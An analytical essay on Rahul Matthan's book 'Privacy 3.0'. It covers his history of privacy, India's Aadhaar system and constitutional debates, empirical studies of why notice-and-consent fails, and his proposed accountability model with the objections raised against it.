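# Rahul Matthan's "Privacy 3.0" and its case against consent-based privacy

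## The book and its history of privacy

*Privacy 3.0: Unlocking Our Data-Driven Future* is a book about privacy law by the Indian technology lawyer Rahul Matthan. HarperCollins India published it in June 2018. Matthan argues that asking people for consent no longer protects them once companies and governments combine personal data on a large scale, and that those who hold the data should be responsible for the harm it causes. He makes this proposal in the last part of the book, after a history of privacy from hunter-gatherers to a 2017 ruling of India's Supreme Court. He uses that history to argue that societies can learn to live with data technologies as they did with earlier ones.

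Matthan is a partner at the law firm Trilegal, where he heads the technology practice, and he writes a weekly column in the newspaper Mint, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Rahul Matthan*. His clients have ranged from telecom operators to internet and data companies. He has also sat on several government committees, including one on the future of India's identity system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Rahul Matthan*. His clients and committee work are relevant background to *Privacy 3.0*, which warns lawmakers against getting in the way of useful data.

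Matthan wants to replace the consent model, which lawyers also call notice and consent. Under this model, a company or public body (the data controller) must tell the person whom the data is about (the data subject) what it wants to collect and why. If the person agrees, the controller may collect the data and use it for that purpose. The model leaves data subjects to judge the risk, assuming that once they have read the notice they can weigh it and refuse. A controller that kept to its notice can also cite the agreement if it is blamed later. Matthan thinks the assumption has failed, because people cannot read or refuse most notices and nobody can foresee what combined data will reveal.

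### Aadhaar and the draft law

"This book would not have been written without Aadhar," Matthan said around the book's launch in August 2018, according to India Business Law Journal's *Trilegal partner pens book on privacy*. Aadhaar is India's biometric identity system, which gives each resident a twelve-digit number and uses fingerprints and iris scans to confirm who holds it. Verfassungsblog's *Privacy and the Indian Supreme Court* reports that by August 2017 the system covered more than a billion people, and that residents without a number could not open a bank account and had trouble getting food rations. According to one reader's summary of the book, *Privacy #5* (2023), electronic checks through Aadhaar cut the cost of verifying a customer from 1,000 rupees to 60, which made loans of 25,000 rupees worthwhile for lenders.

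Opponents drew the opposite conclusion from the same linking of records. Sunil Abraham, in *Is Aadhaar a Breach of Privacy?* (2017), called the system "mass surveillance technology". Matthan's position was somewhere between the two camps. According to Johri's review for Business Standard, *Aadhaar's Orwellian threat* (2018), Matthan accepts that a country which pays subsidies to millions of people needs a common identity system, but fears that the government will use it to link all its other records. A driving licence, a passport and a ration card each have a separate file, and a single number lets an official combine the files.

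Matthan's involvement began on a flight from Bengaluru to Delhi, when he sat next to Nandan Nilekani, the software entrepreneur who then chaired the Aadhaar authority. Matthan granted that Aadhaar had merits but asked him about privacy. India had no privacy statute, and its constitution did not mention the subject. Nilekani told Peermohamed and Krishnan in *Aadhaar has become a whipping boy* (2017) that he wrote to the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, in 2010 to say the country needed a data protection law, and that he asked Matthan to help draft it.

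Matthan worked on a draft privacy law in 2011 and 2012 with the Department of Personnel and Training. Officials from the central bank and the home ministry discussed its outline with private companies at a workshop. Matthan and the department then revised the text to include principles from a committee under the retired judge A.P. Shah. The government lost the 2014 election and the draft went no further. Matthan has since said that the draft relied on consent throughout. He dates his change of mind about consent to about 2016, when the use of big data took off in India and Europe had already settled on its own new regulation. In *Privacy 3.0*, he argues against the kind of consent-based law he had helped draft.

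### From open huts to portable cameras

Matthan divides the book into Privacy 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The first part covers the rise of private spaces. The second, according to the reviewer for The Book Review India, covers the technologies that intruded on those spaces and the legal response. Privacy 3.0 is the period now beginning, in which personal devices constantly collect data and, Matthan thinks, people will have to renegotiate what they expect to keep private.

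Matthan starts with animals. In a herd, solitude is dangerous because each member depends on the others to keep watch. He thinks early human groups lived the same way, and he takes his evidence from anthropologists' accounts of small societies. The !Kung of the Kalahari built their huts so close together that neighbours could pass utensils across without getting up, and they found it bizarre to want to be alone. Among the Mehinaku of central Brazil everyone watched everyone else, and the Semai of Malaya made their walls thin on purpose. These groups were egalitarian, and mutual watching let them catch anyone who failed to meet their obligations to the group.

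Farming changed the arrangement, because people who settled in one place built walls for security and found that the walls also hid them from their neighbours. Privacy inside the house came later. Beds were expensive, so a whole household slept in one, and many houses had a single room until builders put a fireplace in the middle and needed a wall around it to hold up the roof. Specialisation also gave some people time to think, since they could rely on others for food and tools. Matthan values privacy largely because it lets people drop the face they work to keep up in front of others, and he believes that art and science come out of that relief. Johri notes the irony that a technology, building material, first made privacy possible.

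Later technologies weakened privacy. The printing press multiplied copies of what somebody had written. The post carried letters over long distances but left them in the hands of strangers, so Benjamin Franklin, when he ran the American post, made his men swear not to open them. The telegraph was faster, but its operators had to read messages in order to send them. Eastman Kodak's portable camera then ended the assumption that nobody could record a person walking down the street. Newspapers, whose number in America grew from 100 to 900 between 1850 and 1890, had a use for the pictures because many sold on gossip about the rich. According to the publisher's description of Matthan's *Privacy 3.0* (2018), each time a new technology appeared, society "opposed it violently" and then learned to adjust to the drawbacks for the sake of the advantages.

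The camera and the gossip press also prompted the first legal theory of privacy. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, partners in a Boston law firm, published "The Right to Privacy" in the Harvard Law Review in December 1890. They started from an existing common-law rule that each person decides how far to make his thoughts and feelings known to others. They argued that judges could build on this rule to recognise invasion of privacy as a new civil wrong. Matthan sums up their idea as a right to be left alone. He adds that Warren wanted to protect his younger brother Edward, who was gay, a motive that the usual accounts omit.

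The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, though the dates fit. An English law of 1885 punished sexual acts between men in private as well as in public. Ned leased a large house in Sussex in April 1890 and lived there with a circle of gay friends, and the article followed in December. Warren's daughter was six years old at the time, so the article cannot have been a response to reporters intruding on her wedding, as legal scholars claimed for decades. Press coverage of the political family Warren had married into is another possible motive. If Matthan is right about Ned, the story complicates his own theme, because the danger to Ned came from the criminal law and from prejudice, which newspapers and cameras could spread but did not create.

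### The right that India left out

The Indian constitution of 1950 contains no right to privacy, and Matthan went to the committee papers to find out why. In an excerpt from the book on Scroll.in, he concludes that the omission was "the outcome of a conscious choice". K.T. Shah, a member of the Constituent Assembly, put privacy of the home on his list of essential rights in December 1946. In March 1947, K.M. Munshi proposed to make the home inviolable and correspondence secret, and B.R. Ambedkar proposed a ban on unreasonable searches. That April, the sub-committee on fundamental rights produced a draft report that included the secrecy of letters, taken from Germany's Weimar constitution, and the ban on searches, taken from the Fourth Amendment to the US constitution.

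Alladi Krishnaswamy Ayyar objected to both the secrecy of correspondence and the clause on searches. If letters were secret, he wrote, prosecutors could no longer prove a conspiracy from the conspirators' correspondence, and the clause on searches would override parts of a criminal procedure code that had been in use for nearly a century. B.N. Rau, the civil servant and judge who did most to shape the constitution, also thought that a privacy right would burden prosecutors and obstruct justice. In his view, police who heard that something was hidden in a house had to be able to enter at once without waiting for a warrant. These objections prevailed, and the constitution included neither protection.

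Matthan's explanation is that many of the drafters had served as judges and administrators under the British and trusted men like themselves not to abuse such powers. He thinks that trust was a mistake. He also writes that the official debates contain only a passing reference to the secrecy of letters. This may understate how much they dealt with privacy, since The Leaflet's *Kazi Syed Karimuddin* describes a criminal lawyer in the Assembly who "doggedly pursued" privacy as a fundamental right.

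For some years the Supreme Court read the constitution literally. In M.P. Sharma (1954), a search-and-seizure case, eight judges found no fundamental right to privacy like the American one. In Kharak Singh (1963), the police had kept visiting a man at all hours after the case against him failed. The majority again held that the constitution did not guarantee privacy, but Justice Subba Rao wrote a dissent that later judges drew on. Smaller benches then began to recognise the right, tentatively at first. In Gobind, in the mid-1970s, the judges attached privacy to the guarantee of personal liberty in Article 21 but let the public interest override it.

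The smaller benches that had recognised a right to privacy lacked the authority to overrule the eight-judge ruling of 1954. When opponents of Aadhaar went to court, the government's lawyers cited that ruling, and the Court had to convene nine judges. In the Puttaswamy judgment of August 2017, the nine judges held unanimously that privacy is an "intrinsic part of the right to life and personal liberty", as quoted in Dawn's *Press and privacy*. Matthan defends the judgment as a summary of what smaller benches had been saying for more than forty years. But he admits that his own research raises a difficulty, because the judges found privacy implicit in a constitution whose drafters had considered and rejected it, and might have reasoned differently had they known. In September 2018, after the book came out, the Court upheld the Aadhaar Act but narrowed the system's scope.

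### Does adaptation in the past predict adaptation now?

According to the publisher's fuller description of Matthan's *Privacy 3.0*, anxiety about data is "no different" from the anxiety that met "every previous technology we adopted". Matthan takes his cases from technologies that people adopted, which weakens the argument because every case ends in acceptance. A fair test would also include technologies that people fought and then rejected, such as Britain's identity scheme. Matthan recalls that it was running into trouble when he first worried about India's. Britain abandoned the scheme in 2010 and later destroyed the register.

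Even in the cases Matthan does use, people had to work to reduce the dangers. Letters became safer because postal workers swore oaths and legislators made it a crime to open them, and the portable camera led lawyers to invent a new civil wrong. These cases support a narrower claim, that people keep a useful technology and change the law after it has hurt some of them. Matthan makes much the same point in the Mercatus Center interview *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*, where he says "I think we get burnt a bit" and that people then learn how to handle the technology.

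Learning in this way takes time. The computer scientist Robert Fano, cited in *Blown to Bits* (2021), observed that technology had long moved slowly enough for people to learn by trial and error how to use each invention and limit its abuses. According to the book, this ended in the late 1950s with the arrival of computers and electronic communications. In the Mercatus Center interview, Matthan himself puts the cycle of change at six to twelve months.

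Learning also depends on people noticing the injury. Someone photographed off guard in 1890 could see the picture in the newspaper, but someone denied a loan because of combined data may never find out why. Matthan's case against consent rests on the claim that people cannot follow what happens to their data. If that is true, they will have trouble learning from the harm, and whoever writes the rules will have to adapt instead. His history is weak evidence that worries about data will fade as earlier ones did. It is better evidence that the law will have to change, as he goes on to propose.

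Johri complained that Matthan imagined the worst of the Indian state and said nothing about how Silicon Valley companies had let political parties use personal data to influence voters.

The sharpest criticism of the history came in Business Today's *Without Bias*, whose reviewer was research director of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, an Indian think tank. The reviewer sees Matthan in a "double bind". If privacy is a product of technology, it may not be a fundamental human right and matters less than he assumes. If it is essential, as he treats it in the rest of the book, his opening account must be partly wrong. The reviewer suspects the account is wrong, noting that Romans chatted side by side in communal toilets but wore togas that covered them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes much further, holding that privacy is "as old as humanity" and universal, as Kumar reports in *Review of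 Véliz's Ethics of Privacy*.

Matthan answers the first half of the dilemma by arguing that people create rights. They define a right by what they want it to protect or the freedom they want it to allow, and its limits depend on the rights it competes with, such as free speech. He does not think that rights exist in nature, or that privacy follows from ownership in the way John Locke derived other rights. On this view, the late origin of privacy is no argument against it, since fair trials are a human invention too. The book also contains some evidence that the need for privacy is real once people have acquired it. Matthan describes prisons on Jeremy Bentham's panopticon plan, where inmates never knew whether a guard was watching, and reports that many came out with lasting mental damage.

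Matthan's account of India makes part of his history harder to defend. He maintains that India knew privacy long before Warren and Brandeis. Even in a joint family, where several generations share a house, the sons and their wives had spaces of their own, and he expects some notion of privacy in any society with specialised trades. But if custom and the division of labour produced privacy in India, technology was only one of its causes, and the Roman toga looks like another example of privacy that came from something other than technology. A more modest version of the history still holds, in which ancient societies did not formally acknowledge privacy and its content has changed since. The reviewer for The Book Review India puts it in much the same way. The historian Sarah Igo holds a similar view of the American record and warns against treating privacy as "a static, unchanging ideal", a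 phrase that appears in Harper's Magazine's review of her book *The Known Citizen* (2018).

The modest version is enough for Matthan's legal argument, but it has a drawback. If people define privacy by its purposes, they can also weigh it against other purposes, such as cheap credit or better medical research, and Matthan is willing to do so.

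## Why consent fails: the argument and the studies

Matthan made his case against consent a year before the book, in *Beyond Consent* (2017), a discussion paper for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. He argues that the consent model once worked because companies had few reasons to collect data and few other uses for it. Data rarely left the organisation that held it, so people could tell what they were agreeing to.

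He gives three reasons why this has changed: people cannot read or refuse the terms, nobody can foresee what linked databases will reveal, and machine learning can work out sensitive facts from data that nobody needed consent to collect. According to a Deccan Herald column, the book covers the difficulty of reading the terms, which Matthan calls consent fatigue, and the linking of databases. He makes the machine learning argument in the paper and in a 2017 Founding Fuel interview, *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*.

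### Terms that people cannot read or refuse

In the interview, Matthan gives the example of some lenders who had begun to judge loan applicants by how they paid their phone bills and what they bought on Amazon. An applicant denied a loan this way could object if the lender had taken the data without her consent. But she has probably accepted a broad consent clause somewhere without reading it, and the lender can point to it. She also could not easily have refused. Someone who rejects WhatsApp's terms loses touch with friends who use nothing else, so Matthan thinks the choice to opt out "is not a real choice".

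His 2017 paper cites two American studies of reading privacy policies. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated what it would cost if people read every policy, which nobody does. They multiplied the time a typical policy takes to read by the number of websites an average user visits in a year, and valued the hours using wages. The result was 201 hours a year for each user, worth about $3,534, or $781 billion for the whole country. Other sources give different versions of the estimate. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) gives at least 181 hours a year, while *Data Protection*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, gives 76 days. Even the lowest figure is far more time than most people would spend.

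In 2016, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up to NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Almost all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

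People who do read privacy policies may not understand much of them. Bailey, Parsheera and colleagues (2018), in *Disclosures in privacy policies*, gave 155 students at five colleges around New Delhi the policy of WhatsApp, Google, Uber, Flipkart or Paytm and asked ten questions about it. The students scored 5.3 out of 10 on average, and law students did no better than the rest. Someone guessing between "yes", "no" and "policy does not specify" would have scored about three. Between 41% and 51% of those who read the Flipkart, Google and Paytm policies thought the company had to tell them about a data breach, although no policy contained such a promise. The sample was small, but the students were unusually well educated and could all read English, so most Indian internet users would probably do worse.

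A recent experiment gives similar results with a simpler text. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, asked 293 parents to decide whether a young child could use a learning app. All received the same policy, in one of six formats, and then took a six-question quiz on which they needed five correct answers to pass. Parents who saw plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it. Of these parents, 17.4% passed, yet 81.5% said they understood the terms.

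In three of the six groups, parents could consent regardless of their quiz score. In those groups, 97.3% of parents who failed the quiz consented, as did 96.9% of those who passed. Understanding made almost no difference to the decision, perhaps because the terms were acceptable or because the parents were only imagining that their child wanted the app. The experiment shows that a click is poor evidence of understanding, but not that ignorance led any parent to accept terms she would otherwise have refused.

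The best evidence on refusal comes from *I Just Press Allow* (Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 50 people in and around Indian cities who were new to smartphones. A construction worker tried to book a cab through an app that asked for her location, contacts and microphone. She refused several times, and each time the app would not open. She now presses "Allow" on every app, and told the interviewers, "I feel like I'm not really choosing." Popuri and colleagues call this resigned consent. They recruited through personal contacts and local shops, so the interviews cannot show how common resigned consent is, but the interviews show that Matthan's point about WhatsApp applies to other services people depend on.

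These findings also point to a paradox in the consent model, since consent counts only if the person was informed, but a notice full enough to inform her is too much to absorb. Bailey and colleagues mention that PayPal once published a complete list of the third parties with which it shared data. The list named more than 600 organisations over 98 pages, and a user who had studied it could still only accept everything or leave. In their own survey, readers of Google's policy chose "can't say" more often than readers of any other, and Bailey and colleagues suspect that its detail confused them. Shortening the text can also mislead readers. They cite a 2009 study of layered notices, which put a one-screen summary in front of the full policy. Readers decided faster but were no more accurate, and often drew wrong conclusions because they never went past the summary.

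### Uses that nobody foresaw

Matthan argues that even a person who read and understood every policy could not judge the risk, because companies build databases to exchange data with one another. She might agree separately to let one company record her exercise, another her shopping and a third her location. Each agreement may also allow the company to combine its data with other sources. The combination is then lawful, though no notice described what it would reveal. Matthan adds that new businesses often start from such combinations, so the use may not exist yet when she agrees. He thinks the usual safeguard, limiting data to a stated purpose, does little because companies word their purposes broadly to allow for later uses.

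The best-known case, involving Facebook, became public in March 2018, three months before the book came out. Some years earlier, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it and agreed to share their data. At that time, Facebook also let an app collect data about the friends of anyone who installed it, unless those friends had changed their settings. Facebook estimated that Kogan may have obtained data on up to 87 million people, more than half a million of them in India. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used it to build psychological profiles of American voters.

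A Facebook user who shared her page with friends, or with friends of friends, was thinking of people she might meet, but her settings also let a stranger's software copy her data because a friend had taken a quiz. Reading the terms more closely would not have told her that a political consultancy would end up with it. Up to this point, the case fits Matthan's argument well. But Facebook's rules forbade Kogan to pass the data on, so part of the failure was that Facebook did not enforce them. A stricter form of consent, requiring each person to agree for herself, would also have prevented much of the harm, because it would have kept the data of nearly all of the 87 million people from being collected. Facebook had ended most apps' access to friends' data by 2015.

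Other cases are harder to fix in this way. After Facebook bought WhatsApp, the two companies changed their policies so they could share data about people who had joined WhatsApp before the sale. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points to generative AI being trained on material that people had posted for other reasons. It also notes that data about one person often reveals something about others, who have no chance to agree.

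None of these studies measured how often linked data leads to uses people did not foresee, or how often those uses harm them, so Matthan's claim about linked databases rests on reasoning and cases. The closest measurement comes from the survey by Bailey and colleagues, in which only 37% correctly answered a question about whether a company could share a user's profile with an outside business. That shows confusion about sharing the company had already thought of, and uses no one has thought of yet must be harder to judge.

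### Facts that people never disclosed

The consent model protects personal data, and some laws protect sensitive personal data more strictly. Matthan objects that an algorithm can derive sensitive facts from what he calls "ambient data", harmless fragments that may need no consent. A company could then learn something private about a person without asking for it.

When Matthan wrote, the evidence for this came mostly from specialists with large datasets, who had shown, for example, that Facebook likes predict private traits. Language models have made such inference easy. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions the price of a snack, and remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The writer doesn't state a city or an age, but the details point to Doha and an age of about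 28 to 33.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model does this across many posts. They compared three methods on invented users whose posts hinted at eight attributes, including income, occupation and place of birth. All three succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. They then used comments from 208 real Reddit users, after removing any that stated the answer outright. Two of the methods identified age and sex in 85% and 92% of the cases they completed. These rates are somewhat less impressive than they look, because an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age, and a guess at someone's sex is right about half the time. But the model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

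People can reveal personal information without writing anything. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, studied 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. From the advertisements alone, a language model inferred party preference, employment status and education more accurately than predictions based on census statistics. It did about as well as human judges, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. The users had disclosed nothing to the observer; the information came from Facebook's choice of which advertisements to show them. Chen and colleagues note that a browser extension such as an ad blocker could collect the same material with permissions that users routinely grant.

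AI assistants create a newer version of the problem, because people give them private information willingly. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five current models answer routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for invented users with a health condition, a religion or money trouble on record. An assistant might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast without mentioning diabetes. A second model read the replies and tried to guess the secret. When told to protect privacy, three of the assistants almost never stated the secret. But in 16% to 25% of cases, beyond what the second model guessed when there was no secret to find, at least one of five replies let it name the secret within three guesses. A single reply would reveal the secret less often.

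Much of this work uses invented people, and *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a lack of real-world datasets for testing such inference. The studies are strong evidence that someone who agrees to share one fact may be giving away several others, but weaker evidence for Matthan's further claim that companies can learn the same things from data that privacy laws don't cover. Posts and advertising histories that belong to an identifiable user are personal data under most of these laws, so a company would often need a legal basis to collect them.

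### Can better consent solve the problem?

Bailey and colleagues see their results as a reason to write better policies. About 76% of their students correctly answered a question on device data, which most of the policies covered plainly, while only 32% could say whether they could export their data. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which about 80% of participants agreed to terms without opening the link to them, while participants who had the full text on the screen spent nearly a minute on it.

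Ma and colleagues tested how far better presentation can improve parents' understanding of a short privacy policy for a single app. Their most successful format followed the policy with seven illustrated slides, each on screen for at least five seconds, and 41.7% of parents passed the quiz at the first attempt. The difference from plain text was not statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. Parents in that group who failed could review the slides and try again, and 26 of the 48 had passed after both attempts. A company that accepted consent only from people who passed would have turned away almost half of the group.

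Privacy scores require less effort from the reader. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) describes how volunteers at Terms of Service; Didn't Read grade websites' policies from A to E, but warns that visual aids can oversimplify legal terms. A grade would help someone choosing between two shopping sites, but not the construction worker who needed a cab. It also rates what a company has written down, which may not include what another company later infers.

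Other proposals would spare people from deciding on each notice separately. Browser settings such as Global Privacy Control send the same refusal to every site, but Kyi and colleagues object that Chrome and Safari do not offer it and that users cannot vary the choice by type of data. Software could predict what each person would accept, but it would need a great deal of personal data. The leaks that Huang and colleagues found are another reason to be cautious about letting an AI assistant make privacy decisions.

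Kyi and colleagues prefer collective consent. A randomly chosen group, similar in make-up to the people affected, would hear from the company and others, discuss the plan, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. This addresses the paradox because a few people would have time to absorb the information that everyone else cannot. It also suits data that concerns many people at once. But the proposal is an untested design exercise, and a person who disagreed with the group would lose some of the control that consent is meant to give. The group could not foresee every later use either, though it could set conditions on them.

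### Badly designed, insufficient or useless?

The evidence clearly supports the conclusion that companies have designed consent badly. It also supports the stronger conclusion that consent is insufficient even when designed well. Better notices helped only some readers, and no notice can describe an inference that the controller has not yet made. The Carnegie Endowment's *Will India's Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* (2020) likewise concluded that strengthening consent was unlikely to work. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti quotes Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2014 that consent should never have borne "the entire burden of protecting privacy".

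Some writers go further. In *Consent as a Free Pass* (2020), Bietti argues that consent changes what one party may do to another only under fair conditions, including the absence of objectionable differences in power. She thinks online platforms cannot meet these conditions, and that relying on consent harms users by blaming them for outcomes nobody could reasonably have chosen. David Medine, who wrote the CGD post, calls informed consent "clearly dead" and would limit companies to uses of data that fit the service or benefit the customer. These arguments are about what the law should value, so the studies of reading cannot settle them.

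People who don't read a privacy policy may still care about the choice it offers. Popuri and colleagues' interviewees skipped policies because the policies were in English, or because they feared breaking the phone. Some of them protected their privacy in ways they understood. One replaced her profile photograph with a flower after strangers commented on it, and another locked her apps because she shared a phone with her brother. *The Privacy Conundrum* describes the outrage of many Indian users when WhatsApp announced new terms in January 2021. They could hardly have objected so strongly to losing a choice they didn't care about. Kaur's (2025) *Nobody should control the end user* provides some evidence against this. Its survey of 428 Indian internet users found that concern about privacy did not always lead them to protect it.

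Matthan's position is between the last two conclusions. He would no longer require controllers to get consent before collecting data, nor let them use consent as a defence after causing harm. But he would let people stop all or part of the processing once they know what a controller is doing and how it could hurt them. He admits in the Founding Fuel interview that knowing this is difficult, asking "how do we know who has collected data" when companies gather it from the surroundings and from one another. The right to stop depends on the same knowledge that people lacked when they consented, so it cannot protect them by itself, and most of the protection would have to come from making controllers liable.

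## The accountability model and the objections to it

The accountability model would make data controllers liable for harm whether or not people consented. Matthan describes it most fully in the 2017 paper, where he calls it the Rights Model. Controllers know more than anyone else about what they do with data, so he would make them assess the risks and hold them liable for their mistakes.

### Rights, harms and penalties

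Everyone would have four rights over data about them. The right to fair treatment would protect people from biased decisions, such as a bank's refusal to lend to a creditworthy applicant because of his caste. The right to information would let people find out what data a controller holds about them, how it has used the data and who has had access, and require the controller to correct mistakes. The right to data security would oblige controllers to store and transfer data safely. The right against processing would let a person order a controller to stop processing her data, ideally through a dashboard that let her switch off one use at a time and warned her what she would lose, such as turn-by-turn directions if she withheld her location.

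No contract could take these rights away, and people could use them against companies they had never dealt with. The rights would also cover non-personal data, so they would still bind a company that worked out a secret from harmless pieces of data.

Matthan lists four kinds of harm that could result from a breach of these rights. Financial and reputational harm are familiar from other areas of law. Discrimination means unfair treatment over products or services to which a person is entitled. Manipulation of choice, the least precise of the four, occurs when a controller uses someone's data to narrow the options she can see. A controller could still recommend a product, as long as it did not hide the alternatives.

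A controller that caused harm would first have to restore the person to her earlier position, and compensate her if it could not. It would also have to correct a faulty algorithm and notify others who might have been affected. It would have to issue a notification within 24 hours of a data breach. Poor security would be punishable by a fine or imprisonment even if nobody was harmed by the data loss.

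Where several controllers had handled the data and nobody could apportion the blame, Matthan would make them jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover her whole loss from any one of them. He told Founding Fuel that he would probably go after the richest. He wants to make companies careful about sharing data. A company would remain liable after passing data on, so it would have a strong reason to anonymise the data properly first.

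Matthan's model caps damages at 5% of a controller's global turnover. He took the figure from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, but misstated it. The GDPR's highest fine is 4% of global turnover or €20 million, whichever is greater. That limit applies only to fines, and the GDPR sets no ceiling on what victims can recover. Matthan applied the limit to compensation instead, which makes his model weaker than it looks.

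A Data Commissioner would set standards, investigate complaints and award damages. Certified auditors, whom Matthan calls learned intermediaries, would check controllers' algorithms for bias and recommend corrections. Matthan would hold government bodies to the same rules. Most privacy laws exempt the police and security agencies from asking for consent, but his model does not require consent, so it needs no such exemption. A special court, like the one that approves intelligence surveillance in the United States, would decide whether a broad investigation was justified. Matthan admits he does not know what should happen when a person orders the State to stop processing data it uses to confirm her identity, as it does with Aadhaar.

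### An invented example

Suppose a lender decides on loans with a model built on data from an outside supplier. The model wrongly refuses 10,000 applicants from a disadvantaged caste, and each loses 200,000 rupees, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. The total loss is 2 billion rupees, or 200 crore (a crore is ten million). The lender has a turnover of 50 crore and the supplier 5,000 crore. With caps set at 5% of turnover, the lender's is 2.5 crore and the supplier's is 250 crore. This example is invented, but the paper's own examples of bias also concern loans.

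An audit would have three stages. First, the lender would publish the queries it runs on its database, which would expose any query about caste. But a model can discriminate without such a query if it relies on surnames or neighbourhoods. Second, the auditor would compare the model's inputs with its outputs in a black box audit. Third, if applicants with the same income and repayment record got different answers depending on caste, the auditor could demand to see the algorithm itself. But the auditor would need to know each applicant's caste to make this comparison, and the lender is not supposed to look that up. Matthan suggests that auditors could add noise to blur a biased pattern, though random noise alone would not remove a consistent gap between two groups.

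Once the bias was known, the applicants would pursue the supplier, because it could pay the full 200 crore and stay under its cap. According to Founding Fuel, its only defence would be that it had not caused the harm. If it showed that its data was accurate and the lender's model had introduced the bias, the applicants could claim only from the lender. They would then share 2.5 crore, or 2,500 rupees each for a loss of 200,000 rupees. If the defence failed, the supplier would pay the full 200 crore. Matthan does not explain whether it could recover part of that from the lender.

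This assumes that the cap applies to all the claims together. If it applied to each claim separately, it would make no difference here, because each claim of 200,000 rupees is far below the cap of 2.5 crore. The lender would then owe up to 200 crore, four times its annual turnover, and would go bankrupt. It is unclear which Matthan meant, because he writes that damages can "under no circumstances" exceed 5% of turnover, but also that controllers must compensate people "to the full extent of any loss". It is also unclear whether fines count towards the cap.

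The example also shows a weakness in tying liability to turnover. Five percent of a small turnover is a small sum, yet Matthan told Founding Fuel that a small company that misused a large dataset could face fines as large as Facebook's. If the cap covers all claims, the lender that made the biased decisions risks a hundredth as much as its supplier.

### From the paper to the book and after

*Privacy #5*, a reader's summary, gives the fullest account of the alternative in *Privacy 3.0*. According to the summary, Matthan would give controllers a chance to remedy harm before penalising them, and he suggests that agencies could rate controllers as they rate bonds, from AAA downwards. In the 2017 paper he had already made remedy the controller's first duty and suggested publishing auditors' findings as ratings.

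His attitude to punishment seems to have changed more. In the paper he wanted penalties on the European scale. In the book, according to the same summary, he opposes them, because hackers may be to blame for a leak and even the designers of an algorithm may not understand it. The Business Today reviewer, however, says the book proposes a framework that "penalises data controllers for any privacy breach". The two accounts are compatible if controllers are penalised only when they fail to put things right. Matthan had moved in that direction by August 2017, when he told Founding Fuel that auditors should correct inadvertent mistakes and the law should punish people who set out to do harm, though he would still have held a company liable for unintended bias.

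His column *Data Protection: Moving Beyond Consent*, which BloombergQuint ran in March 2018, adds a right to move one's data between providers, such as from one hospital to a competitor. It does not mention a period for remedy or ratings.

Matthan has been less consistent about whether collecting data requires consent. In the 2017 paper, controllers do not need consent but may ask for it, for instance because other countries require it. That September, in Founding Fuel's *The future of privacy*, he allowed one possible exception, for children. In the March 2018 column he wrote that consent "will always be necessary" to sign up to a service, but that a further consent to the use of personal data should not protect the controller from liability. Business Today's reviewer nevertheless understood the book as not requiring consent before data is used.

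In *Rahul Matthan Seeks the Protocol*, a December 2023 interview on the podcast The Seen and the Unseen, Matthan recalls the argument of his 2017 paper and says "you cannot collect my data without my consent". In the paper, he argues the opposite. Consent is no defence in any of the versions once harm has occurred, but under the 2017 model a company that gathers data without asking has done nothing wrong until someone comes to harm. The 2023 version makes the collection itself a breach of the rules, so accountability adds to consent instead of replacing it.

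### Would the model take away people's choice?

The Takshashila Institution invited twelve people from law, technology, finance and policy to discuss the paper in September 2017, and Matthan chaired the discussion. *Charting a New Framework for Data Protection in India* (Venkataraman and Patri, 2017) records their objections. Some concerned autonomy, since consent lets a person refuse a company she distrusts or trust one despite the danger. A law that overrode her decision might imply that the State knows what is best for her.

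Matthan has a good reply to this. His model takes a defence away from the controller but leaves people free to use whatever services they like. European law treats defective products similarly. A buyer may choose a cheap kettle, but she cannot sign away her claim if it injures her. Matthan also argues that a right to stop processing gives people more control than a form they cannot understand. The reply works less well for someone who knowingly accepts a risk to get something she values, such as a loan from a lender with an experimental model. If the lender cannot limit its liability, it may not lend to her.

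The roundtable's compromise was a "consent+" model. Controllers would be liable despite consent only where one could reasonably infer that the person had not agreed to harm, or even to the probability of harm. This would preserve some of people's freedom to take risks, but its effect depends on what counts as agreeing to harm. If a clause in the terms were enough, every company would add one, and the problem Matthan set out to solve would return; otherwise, the result would be close to his own model. Another suggestion was to override consent only in sectors where harm is likely, which would be easier to apply because lawmakers could name the sectors in advance.

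Business Today's reviewer accepts that companies should be liable but thinks that dropping consent "may not be the right step", and would rather improve it with privacy scores or short videos. The experiments on better notices give this remedy limited support, since many people still failed to understand the terms. But a duty to ask can protect even people who understand little, because a company may not take data from anyone it has not asked. Matthan's 2023 version of the model meets this objection, but only by keeping the consent forms he considers meaningless.

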